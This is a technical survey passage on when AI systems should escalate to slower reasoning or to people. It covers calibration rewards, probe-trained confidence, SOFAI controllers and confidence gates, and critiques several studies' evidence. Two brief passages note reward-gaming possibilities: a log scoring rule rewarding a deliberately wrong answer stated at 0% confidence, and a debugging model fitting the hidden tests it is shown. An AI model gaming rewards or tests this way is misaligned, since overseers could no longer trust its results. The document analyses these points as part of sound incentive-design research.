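If a model has useful information but acts on it badly, developers can try to correct the decision directly. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, a lender would approve a loan, or readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

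To separate the choice to escalate from the model's confidence in itself, the researchers included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model in the prompt. For example, the prompt might say that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers then estimated each model's implied threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

These thresholds varied widely, even within a family of models. Qwen3.5-9B had a threshold of 56%, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B had one of 81%. In the GPT-5 family, the larger model had the lower threshold, with GPT-5-mini at 53% and GPT-5-nano at 91%. An operator who replaces one model with another from the same family may therefore get a very different amount of escalation. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100%, which means that they would escalate most cases even if the accuracy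 figure were 100%.

The prompt did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. If acting wrongly costs four times as much as escalating, the best threshold under Chow's rule is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The researchers gave two models this cost ratio, with and without extended thinking, and counted how often their choices matched the best policy.

| What the model gets | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
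|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy figure and stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy figure and extended thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost had almost no effect on Qwen unless extended thinking was also enabled. GPT-5-mini improved with the stated cost alone, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely. The runs with extended thinking used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but combining it with a stated cost clearly helped both models.

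Fine-tuning worked better still when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples about hotels, loans and toxic comments. The examples compared the expected cost of acting with the cost of escalating. If the model is 70% accurate and an error costs 4 times as much as an escalation, the expected cost of acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 escalations, so the model should escalate. At 80% accuracy, the expected cost is 0.8 escalations, so it should act. The tuned model made the best choice in nearly every case, including 100% of cases about films, which its training had not covered.

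This transfer is less impressive because the prompt still contained the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed it, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell from 100% to about 84%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the best choice depends most on the exact figure, the score fell to between 48% and 68%. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the training improved control but left monitoring unchanged. An operator who already has a reliable accuracy figure could do the same calculation in one line of code.

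### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also improve the confidence signal itself. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which has the model produce many answers and strengthens whatever earned the most reward. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best average score to the true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added one such rule, the Brier score, to the usual reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If q is the stated confidence, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

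reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns for three levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the model reports its confidence honestly (q = p), which leaves p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer that is most likely to be right.

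Some other proper scoring rules would break this second property. Suppose the reward used the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score prevents this because its penalty cannot exceed 1. With the Brier reward, the honest model earns 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still earns 0.

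The mathematics shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore describes RLCR as an incentive for calibration, not a guarantee. Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed, then tested the trained model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

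| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

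After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence ranked answers no better than chance. The Brier reward improved both calibration and discrimination but lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, discrimination barely fell, while calibration got much worse. Losing calibration is less harmful to a gate than losing discrimination, because rescaling can repair calibration but not ranking.

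On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the correctness-trained model's answers still had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, at 0.72, despite an ECE of 0.36. On the other six datasets, its AUROC was only 0.60.

Results for mathematics were weaker. The Brier reward kept accuracy at about 73%, cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, but the separate classifier had the same ECE and an AUROC of 0.78. A version first trained on written examples of uncertainty analysis matched the classifier's AUROC, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the base model.

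The training reward affected calibration more than the prompt did. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

### Learning from a probe

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used a probe instead of reinforcement learning to train confidence. They trained the probe on a model's activations just before its answer. They then had the model answer thousands of trivia questions, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned a base model from the same family on the edited text. The resulting model states the better estimate itself, so users don't need access to its activations.

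The researchers compared this with rescaling the original model's stated confidence. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, with all training and rescaling done on TriviaQA.

| Confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | Three other sets: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Rescaled | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Learned from the probe | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

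On TriviaQA, rescaling gave the best calibration of the three methods, but only learning from the probe improved the ranking. Learning from the probe also held up better on new questions, although its ECE there, 0.113, was still nearly five times the TriviaQA figure. Accuracy rose by about two points on both sets of questions, which the researchers attribute mainly to starting from the base model.

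The probe mostly tracks which questions the model can answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.65. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, Xi and colleagues looked at questions where the model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe's average score for these answers was 0.67, and the other confidence measures they tested ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. A gate would fail to escalate many of these errors, because neither the probe nor the model trained on it detects a consistent misconception.

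### Training for a stated target

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to decide for itself whether to answer or abstain, rather than state its confidence and leave the decision to an external threshold. The user puts a target in the prompt, such as 90%, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher than that. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer, where p is the target. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer gets −9, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is right more than 90% of the time.

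An earlier method used the same reward, but its models behaved alike at every target. He and colleagues traced the failure to the training algorithm, which draws several answers to each question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a target of 50%, and 1 and −9 at a target of 90%. Both pairs become 1 and −1 after these steps, so the larger penalty has no effect. Groups of answers that also include an abstention keep some of the difference, but they were rare.

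The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Large penalties could then dominate the training, so RLEC gradually shrinks all the rewards at high targets, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. With Qwen3-4B, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased average abstention across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. Average accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still about 9 points below the highest target.

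He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, using the target as the threshold on RLCR's stated confidence. When the models had to answer every question, both methods gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training. With a 30-billion-parameter model, RLCR fell short of the targets by 2.5 percentage points on average over all the questions, and RLEC by 0.1. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RLEC again had the smaller shortfall, but RLCR had the better overall score, which credits right answers and penalizes wrong ones. Both methods failed on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. The larger model could answer fewer than one in ten of them and missed the targets by about 37 points with either method.

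RLEC was better than RLCR at meeting the target, but not at picking out errors. When the two methods answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar. RLEC's was slightly lower with all questions weighted equally, and RLCR's with all benchmarks weighted equally. Resetting RLCR's threshold on labelled examples could probably remove some of its shortfall in meeting the target. RLEC does allow finer control, because its behaviour changed fairly smoothly as the target rose one point at a time, while RLCR's stated confidences were all multiples of 10%.

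The benefit rule for escalation needs more than the model's own accuracy, even if that accuracy is estimated perfectly. Gatekeeper trains small models to defer, and *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a small model's confidence for use alongside a larger model. The latter compares the confidence stated with each sampled answer to a single accuracy estimate for the whole group of samples, so the small model learns its chance of success on the question. But the reward depends only on the small model's answers, so the small model can't learn from this training which questions the larger model would also get wrong.

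## Experiments with a separate controller over fast and slow solvers

A controller separate from both solvers can learn where the slow solver helps by recording how each one has performed. Researchers at IBM and several universities built SOFAI this way and took its structure from a psychological theory.

### Two-systems theory and the problem of the switch

Two-systems theory divides human thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow, effortful deliberation (System 2). Daniel Kahneman popularized it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, illustrates it with a bet. People choose between a small tray with one red marble among 10 and a large tray with nine among 100, and they win a prize if they draw a red one. The small tray gives a 10% chance and the large one 9%, but people often choose the large tray because it has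 more red marbles. On the traditional account, people count the red marbles intuitively and compare the proportions only when they deliberate.

People therefore need some way of knowing when to stop trusting their intuition. The traditional answer is that System 2 monitors System 1 and takes over when their answers conflict. De Neys points out that this is circular, because System 2 must already be running to produce an answer that could conflict with System 1's.

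He considers and rejects several repairs. A low-effort form of deliberation might do the monitoring, but if it can find the right answer, full deliberation is unnecessary, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with the intuition. A separate third system would also need System 2's answer before it could detect a conflict. Running both systems all the time would remove the need for a switch, but it would waste effort on easy questions, and no one could rely on System 1's answer until System 2 had finished.

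De Neys proposes instead that intuition often supplies both answers, with different strengths. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths, each between 0 and 1, then uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation starts when U passes a threshold. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, U is 0.3, and the person would probably follow the stronger intuition. With strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, U is 0.9, and the person would probably deliberate. Deliberation changes the strengths, and it stops once U falls below the threshold again.

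De Neys offers the formula as a first sketch, and it works only if intuition can produce the right answer as well as the wrong one. Otherwise, only feedback from outside the person can reveal a problem. A confidence gate has the same weakness when the fast solver is consistently wrong. To avoid the circularity, the controller can consult records of how the slow solver did on earlier cases or run an external check on the fast solver's answer. SOFAI uses records for grid navigation and an external check for planning.

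### How SOFAI works

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) set out the design in the hope that it would be faster, more flexible and better at making decisions than a system without a controller or without both kinds of solver. One of the controller's three functions is to make the usual gating decision in real time. It receives the fast solver's answer and confidence and chooses whether to call the slow solver, as *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) explains.

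The learning function stores every decision, along with which solver made it and how well it turned out. The fast solver uses these records, so it can learn from the slow solver's moves as well as its own.

The reflective function runs between problems. The controller solves some old problems again with the slow solver alone and compares the results with what the system did. If the slow solver would have done better, the controller becomes more likely to call it. Learning when deliberation helps still takes extra computation, but this happens when nobody is waiting for the answer. In the version that *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes, reflection happens after every 25 trajectories and covers the most recent 20% of those in the store.

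### The real-time algorithm, line by line

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, give the algorithm for an agent that crosses a grid one move at a time. The fast solver proposes a move and a confidence. The controller starts by computing its trust in the fast solver:

trust = the lower of the confidence and the share of the fast solver's past moves that broke no constraint

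An overconfident solver with a poor record therefore gets little trust.

Next, the controller compares trust with a risk-aversion setting between 0 and 1, and compares the reward on the current path with the average for paths that reached the same cell. If trust is higher than risk aversion and the reward is about average, the controller accepts the fast solver's move immediately.

If either test fails, the controller considers the slow solver. It divides the slow solver's expected running time by the time remaining. If the result is above 1, there isn't enough time, so the fast solver's move stands. Occasionally the controller picks one of the two solvers at random, with equal probability, so that it keeps gathering experience of both. It does this less often when risk aversion is high.

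In the remaining cases, the controller weighs gain against cost. It calls the slow solver if

expected reward of the slow solver − expected reward of the proposed move ≥ expected cost − reflection

Reflection is the adjustment the controller makes after solving old problems again. A positive value makes a call to the slow solver more likely.

Suppose the fast solver's confidence is 90%, but only 70% of its past moves broke no constraint, so trust is 0.7. If risk aversion is 0.5 and the path is going normally, the controller accepts the move. If risk aversion is 0.8, the controller checks whether to call the slow solver, which is expected to use 20 of the remaining 100 milliseconds, or 0.2 of the time left. If the expected gain is 0.15 on the same scale, the controller keeps the fast move. If reflection is 0.1, the gain only has to reach 0.1, so the controller calls the slow solver.

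The final comparison is a version of the benefit rule, p₂ − p₁ > c, with expected rewards in place of probabilities. The fast solver's confidence can affect only whether the controller makes this comparison.

### The grid experiment

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues generated 10 grids at random and ran 500 trajectories on each. In every grid, 18 cells and four directions of movement carried penalties. An agent lost 50 points for each constraint it broke and 4 for each move, and it gained 10 for reaching the goal. Each move had a 10% chance of taking the agent to a different cell from the one it had chosen.

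The fast solver made a set share of its moves at random and otherwise chose the move with the best past results. The slow solver used a psychological model of human choice, in which attention shifts between keeping the path short and respecting the constraints. Its estimates of each move's value came from earlier reinforcement learning. The table shows averages for the fast solver that moved at random 25% of the time, with standard deviations in brackets.

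| | Reward | Length in moves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver | −453 (652) | 12.2 (15.3) | 1.3 ms (1.2) |
| Slow solver | −208 (437) | 11.5 (16.3) | 236 ms (338) |
| SOFAI | −122 (191) | 9.4 (11.9) | 70 ms (187) |

SOFAI had the best average reward and took less than a third of the slow solver's time, but the standard deviations are much larger than the differences between the averages. The 5,000 trajectories also aren't independent, because those on the same grid share its layout and the experience the system has built up there. If they were independent, the 87-point gap between SOFAI and the slow solver would be far too large to put down to chance, even with such large standard deviations. The true sample size is closer to 10 grids, and the paper gives no results for individual grids.

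The controller adapted to the quality of the fast solver. When every fast move was random, it relied mostly on the slow solver and got about the same reward (−213 against −208). With better fast solvers, it used the slow solver less as experience accumulated. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues compare this to a person learning a skill.

The experiment has no controller that calls the slow solver at random, so it can't show how much the controller's choice of when to call it contributed. Random variation alone can help on these grids. The fast solver with no random moves tended to get stuck in loops and had an average reward of −622, worse than the −453 of the version that moved at random a quarter of the time. Switching between two solvers might break such loops regardless of why the controller switches.

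Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also found that raising risk aversion from its minimum of 0 to its maximum of 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34%, cut the average number of broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94, and improved the reward from −201 to −121.

The reward and standard deviation at risk aversion 1 are identical to SOFAI's figures in the main experiment, so the main result evidently comes from the same run. At that setting, trust can't exceed risk aversion, so the controller made the full comparison for every move if there was enough time, regardless of the fast solver's confidence. At risk aversion 0, confidence has an effect only if trust is exactly zero. A difference between, say, 60% and 90% confidence therefore has no effect at either setting. SOFAI's best-known result is evidence for choosing solvers by their past records, but it doesn't test a confidence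 gate.

### What the ablation tables show

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. They varied the tolerance, a multiplier in the test of whether the current path is going worse than average, and ran SOFAI with and without reflection. The next table gives average reward and time, using the same tolerance (0.95) and fast solver as the main experiment.

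| Penalized directions | Slow solver alone | SOFAI | SOFAI with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | −40, 63 ms | −104, 27 ms | −94, 37 ms |
| Four | −158, 101 ms | −211, 28 ms | −196, 34 ms |

Here the slow solver gets a better reward on its own than SOFAI does. The number of penalized directions can't explain the reversal, since the main experiment also had four of them. The two tables cover 60 combinations of tolerance, reflection, fast solver and number of penalized directions. SOFAI was faster than the slow solver in 56 of these combinations, but had a better average reward in only one, by less than two points.

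With four penalized directions, the reported counts of broken constraints don't fit the scoring rule. SOFAI appears to do better, averaging 1.72 broken constraints against the slow solver's 2.62. The rule subtracts 50 points for each broken constraint and 4 for each move, and adds 10 for reaching the goal. Under that rule, the average rewards and lengths imply about 3.3 broken constraints for SOFAI and 2.5 for the slow solver.

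Reflection made the system call the slow solver more often, raising its share of moves from 25% to 38% with three penalized directions. This should improve the reward and take more time. Time did go up in every comparison with three penalized directions, but when the fast solver made no random moves, reflection lowered the reward from −38 to −44. These results, from the paper's own tables, contradict the claim by Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues that reflection brought consistent improvements on every measure.

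The main experiment and the ablation might disagree because they used different levels of risk aversion. Under the published algorithm, the tolerance has no effect at risk aversion 1. Changing it did affect the ablation results, so the ablation probably used a lower risk aversion. In the main experiment, SOFAI's reward at risk aversion 0 was −201, hardly better than the slow solver's −208. The slow solver's average also differed by 50 points between the two experiments, more than half of SOFAI's original advantage.

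The claim that SOFAI makes better decisions than either solver alone is therefore not well supported. The evidence for a trade-off between speed and reward is much stronger, because SOFAI nearly always took less time than the slow solver but usually earned a lower reward.

### Planning with an exact check

Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, applied SOFAI to planning, where the system produces a whole sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* gives results for 100 problems in each of six standard domains, such as stacking blocks and the Tower of Hanoi. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model fine-tuned on planning problems. The slow solver was a symbolic planner, either FastDownward or LPG. Each solver had 60 seconds per problem.

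The controller in this version simulates the proposed plan and counts how many goals the plan reaches. If the plan reaches all of them, the controller accepts it. Otherwise, the controller calls the symbolic planner if there is time.

| Planner | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 70.8% | 68.0% | 2.2 s |
| FastDownward | 76.2% | 76.2% | 17.1 s |
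| SOFAI with FastDownward | 84.3% | 81.0% | 8.7 s |
| LPG | 100% | 45.5% | 0.7 s |
| SOFAI with LPG | 100% | 76.2% | 2.4 s |

With an exact check and enough time, the combined system can solve every problem that either solver can solve. In the block-stacking domain, Plansformer solved 68 problems, FastDownward solved 51, and the combined system solved 83, because each solver solved some problems that the other missed.

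LPG alone solved every problem, in less than a third of the time that Plansformer, the fast solver, took. Adding Plansformer produced shorter plans because 96% of its correct plans were as short as possible. The controller didn't select for length, since it checked only whether a plan worked.

A check may also cover only some of the answers a solver can give. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues, 2024) tested SOFAI-v2, a later version of SOFAI, on graph colouring. The task is to give each point in a network one of a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. The controller checked each colouring, told the language model Mistral-7B which pairs clashed, and let it try again before calling a symbolic solver.

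A program can check a colouring quickly, but proving that no colouring exists may take a very long search. SOFAI-v2 accepted the language model's answer of "not solvable" without checking it. On networks of 50 points, it scored 54% when none of the problems had a solution and 0% when all of them did. A system that always answered "not solvable" would have scored 100% and 0%. The symbolic solver scored zero on both sets because it ran out of time. The paper acknowledges that holding SOFAI-v2 and the symbolic solver to different standards of proof can bias the results. It also counts a problem as solved if any of three runs succeeded, so its success rates are higher than a user would see from a single run.

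### SOFAI-LM

In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues replaced the symbolic solver with a reasoning model. In the main tests of their system, SOFAI-LM, the fast solver was Granite 3.3 8B with reasoning mode turned off, and the slow solver was an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1.

The controller checks the fast model's answer. If the answer fails, the controller describes what went wrong and asks again, up to 15 times. In one example, the model gave the same colour to three points that were all connected to each other. The controller listed the three clashes and showed a correct colouring of just those points, and the model's next attempt was right.

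The other task was debugging Python and C++ programs from DebugBench, a collection of programs that each contain one deliberately added bug. The controller sent each repaired program to the programming site LeetCode, which ran it on hidden tests. If the program failed, the controller showed the model a failing input, the program's output and the correct output.

If the fast model uses up its attempts or stops improving, the controller calls the reasoning model. Khandelwal and colleagues tried giving the reasoning model the problem alone, the problem with an earlier attempt, or the full history. The problem alone worked best for graph colouring, while the extra information helped with debugging. They suggest that a failed program is useful because only a small part of it needs fixing, whereas a bad colouring may need changes everywhere.

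| Task | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 25 points | 42% | 2% |
| Debugging, Python | 70% | 37% |
| Debugging, C++ | 73% | 40% |

These differences are large, but the comparison was unequal. The fast model got up to 15 attempts, each followed by a check and specific feedback, while the reasoning model on its own got one attempt and no feedback. Extra attempts could make a large difference even without feedback. A solver with an independent 2% chance on each attempt would solve 26% of problems within 15 checked attempts. Real attempts at the same problem aren't independent, so this isn't a prediction for DeepSeek R1. A fairer test would give the reasoning model the same 15 attempts and the same feedback.

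In debugging, the controller used the hidden tests both to guide the model and to score the result. A model that sees the correct output for each failing case could pass by fitting its program to those cases, and the study has no other tests that would reveal this.

The paper is inconsistent about speed. It reports that the reasoning model was faster on average than the fast model with 15 attempts, but concludes in the same passage that repeated attempts by the fast model take much less time. All the models were small, so the results don't show how SOFAI-LM would compare with a large reasoning model.

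The controller never uses the fast model's assessment of its own answers, so that assessment can't explain any of the gain. The gain comes from some combination of extra attempts, detailed feedback and the final call to the reasoning model, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The final call probably contributed little on graph colouring, since the reasoning model alone solved only 2% of the problems. The paper also reports 42% for the best version of the feedback loop in a separate comparison of feedback formats. Giving the fast model 15 attempts with only "right" or "wrong" after each would show how much the detailed feedback adds.

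### Why results with checks don't carry over to confidence

Cao and colleagues distinguish methods that rely on an external verifier from their own, which uses the model's reports about itself to decide when to retry or stop. The distinction is especially important when a system makes repeated attempts. An exact check rejects every wrong answer, so another attempt can use up time but can't introduce an error. A confidence gate sometimes accepts a wrong answer, and each new attempt adds another chance of this happening.

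Suppose a fast model can't solve a problem, and the gate accepts 10% of its wrong answers. The chance of accepting an error is 10% after one attempt, but 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, if the model gets up to 15 independent attempts. With an exact check, the chance would stay at zero and the problem would go to the slow solver. A loop that works well with a test suite could therefore accept many wrong answers if an engineer replaced the tests with a confidence score and changed nothing else.

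Unlike a confidence score, a failed check also gives the model information it can use to repair its answer, such as which two points clash.

### A confidence-driven controller in Doom

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested a separate controller that uses confidence and compared it with random choice. The fast solvers were small models that choose from a list of options in a single step and give a probability for each option. They picked commands in the video game Doom, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item or opening a door. The slow solver was Qwen3.6-35B, a reasoning model. Accuracy means agreement with a rule-based program on 600 game situations.

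The table shows the results when the controller sent the 30% of cases with the lowest confidence to the reasoning model, which was 69% accurate on its own.

| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy with escalation | Gain over random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, decision version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
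| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

The four models are about equally accurate, but the benefit of the gate depends on how well each model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For Kev and Strands, the gate did no better than escalating at random. Calibration did not reliably predict AUROC, since the two models with the lowest ECE ranked only in the middle on AUROC.

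Bailo had picked the best model and the 30% rate on the same questions he used to measure the gain. When he chose them using half the games and tested on the other half, the gain over random escalation was 13 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 18. The advantage over the better solver alone was only 5 points, with an interval from −12 to 11. The gate clearly chose better than chance, but the combined system may be no more accurate than the reasoning model alone. A firmer benefit is that the system called the reasoning model on only a fraction of the cases.

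Among situations of the same kind, the base version of Laya's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. Its confidence was high in fights and at doors, where it usually did well, and low when the right choice was to collect an item or leave. This was enough for escalation because its accuracy varied so much between kinds of situation, from 0% when it should have left to 98% in fights. When Bailo shuffled the order of the options, Laya's overall AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.72 and its gain over random escalation fell from 15 points to 7.

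These figures apply only if the reasoning model has as long as it needs. In live play, the game continued while the model reasoned, and in the main versions its plans took effect a median of 9 to 29 seconds after the scene they were based on. The controller also called the reasoning model when the player seemed stuck, for example after several failed commands. No version reached the exit in any of 33 games.

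Bailo included a control that the SOFAI experiments lack. He kept the same gate but replaced the reasoning model with a fixed command to explore. With the decision version of Laya, this control covered as much of the map as the full system and opened slightly more doors (9.7 per game against 8.0). The player died more often, 2.7 times per game against 1.3, but with three games per version that difference could be chance. Most of the improvement in exploration therefore came from interrupting the fast model and sticking to a new plan, which the fixed command did as well as the reasoning model.

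The reasoning model also made mistakes. Bailo's prompt included the fact that some doors in Doom need keys, but the game description the model received didn't show whether a door was locked. In the three main versions, all 25 plans that failed did so at a closed door. In 17 of those cases, the model concluded that it needed a key, although it could have opened the doors on the route without one.

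*SOMA* (2026) reverses the usual roles by having a fast decision model monitor a slow model's reasoning as it unfolds. The fast model passes its judgements to a controller, which can intervene before the slow model finishes.

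## Experiments that use a model's own confidence to start longer reasoning

Many language models can either answer immediately or write out a chain of reasoning first, so a confidence gate can use one model as both the fast and the slow solver. The gate then escalates by letting the model reason, giving it another attempt, or having it repair an attempt that seems to have gone wrong.

### Answer first, then decide whether to reason

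Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested the simplest version, in which the model answers each question directly and, if its confidence is below a threshold, answers again with reasoning turned on. They compared four confidence signals that need no training or repeated sampling: stated confidence, P(True), the answer's perplexity (a measure of its average token probability), and the margin between the two most probable options. They used three open models and seven sets of questions, from commonsense to graduate-level science.

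They set each threshold on 10% of the questions, choosing the one that used the fewest tokens while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of reasoning on every question. The table shows the signal that avoided the most reasoning for each model. The last column shows the accuracy of a gate that reasons on the same share of questions, chosen at random.

| Model and signal | Never reasons | Always reasons | Gate | Questions with reasoning | Random gate |
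|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, margin | 54.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 68% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, P(True) | 67.8% | 83.8% | 82.8% | 74% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 57.8% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 91% | 77.1% |

All three gates beat random choice, but the share of tokens they saved was smaller than the share of questions on which they skipped reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved 13% of the tokens it would have saved by never reasoning. On the same measure, Qwen3-32B saved 19% and Qwen3-8B saved 7%. This is probably because questions a model can answer confidently also need less reasoning.

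No signal was best for every model. P(True) was the only useful one for Qwen3-32B, but for GPT-OSS-20B both P(True) and stated confidence often did worse than random choice. Savings also depended on the type of question. On general knowledge and some commonsense sets, the two larger models could save 30–50% of their tokens with no loss of accuracy. They saved little on GSM8K, because direct answers to its arithmetic problems are usually wrong, and little on the science questions of GPQA, where confidence predicted errors poorly.

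Lewis-Lim and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal gate would do by starting reasoning only when the direct answer was wrong. With GPT-OSS-20B, it would get 85.0% of questions right, more than the model gets by always reasoning, because reasoning turned about 5% of the answers from right to wrong. The ideal gate would reason on 46% of all questions and correct the answer on 31%, so even with perfect error detection, about a third of the extra reasoning would not fix the answer.

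*ThinkJev* (2026) shows how much this waste varies between tasks. With Qwen3.5-27B, the gate sent 77.1% of one group of generated problems to longer reasoning, which raised accuracy on that group from 52.3% to 87.5%. It also sent 97.8% of chess puzzles, but this raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 45.8%. The model's low confidence on the chess puzzles was justified, since it was usually wrong, but it still couldn't solve most of them by thinking longer.

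### Judging the answer as well as the question

A controller can learn where reasoning helps if its training data includes the results of both solvers. He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, built a controller of this kind, called IDPR. It reads the question, the fast answer and a set of measurements, including the answer's token probabilities, its length, and whether it is repetitive, cut off or in the wrong format. From these, a neural network predicts how much better the slow answer would be and how many tokens it would take. The controller calls the slow solver if

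predicted gain − λ × predicted cost ≥ threshold

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. This is the benefit rule with learned estimates in place of known probabilities.

The fast and slow solvers were two different models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The fast one, based on Qwen2.5-Math, gave only a final answer, while the slow one, OpenR1-Distill, reasoned at length. He and Feng chose the threshold on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested the system on 5,000 others. IDPR escalated 410 of these, and the researchers compared it with three other ways of choosing 410 problems. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

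| How the 410 problems were chosen | Errors fixed | Right answers lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | – | – | 47.90% |
| At random | 55 | 112 | 46.76% |
| Smallest margin | 47 | 50 | 47.84% |
| Lowest average token probability | 87 | 71 | 48.22% |
| IDPR | 111 | 60 | 48.92% |

Random escalation lowered accuracy, so the slow solver was evidently worse than the fast one on a typical problem in this test. IDPR was better than either confidence score at identifying the exceptions, where the slow solver did better. Its advantage over token probability came entirely from the harder half of the problems. On GSM8K, the easier half, token probability did slightly better.

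The gain was small for the compute it took. A fast answer used about 5 tokens and a slow one more than 6,000, so each additional right answer required roughly 50,000 tokens. On He and Feng's combined score for accuracy and compute, the fast solver alone did better than IDPR. A stricter threshold barely raised the share of slow calls that fixed an error, from 27.1% at the main setting to 27.6% when IDPR escalated only 2.1% of the problems.

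He and Feng argue that IDPR has an advantage over routers because it can use the fast answer. Their results support using a learned controller rather than a single confidence score. But they didn't test a router, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from using the fast answer.

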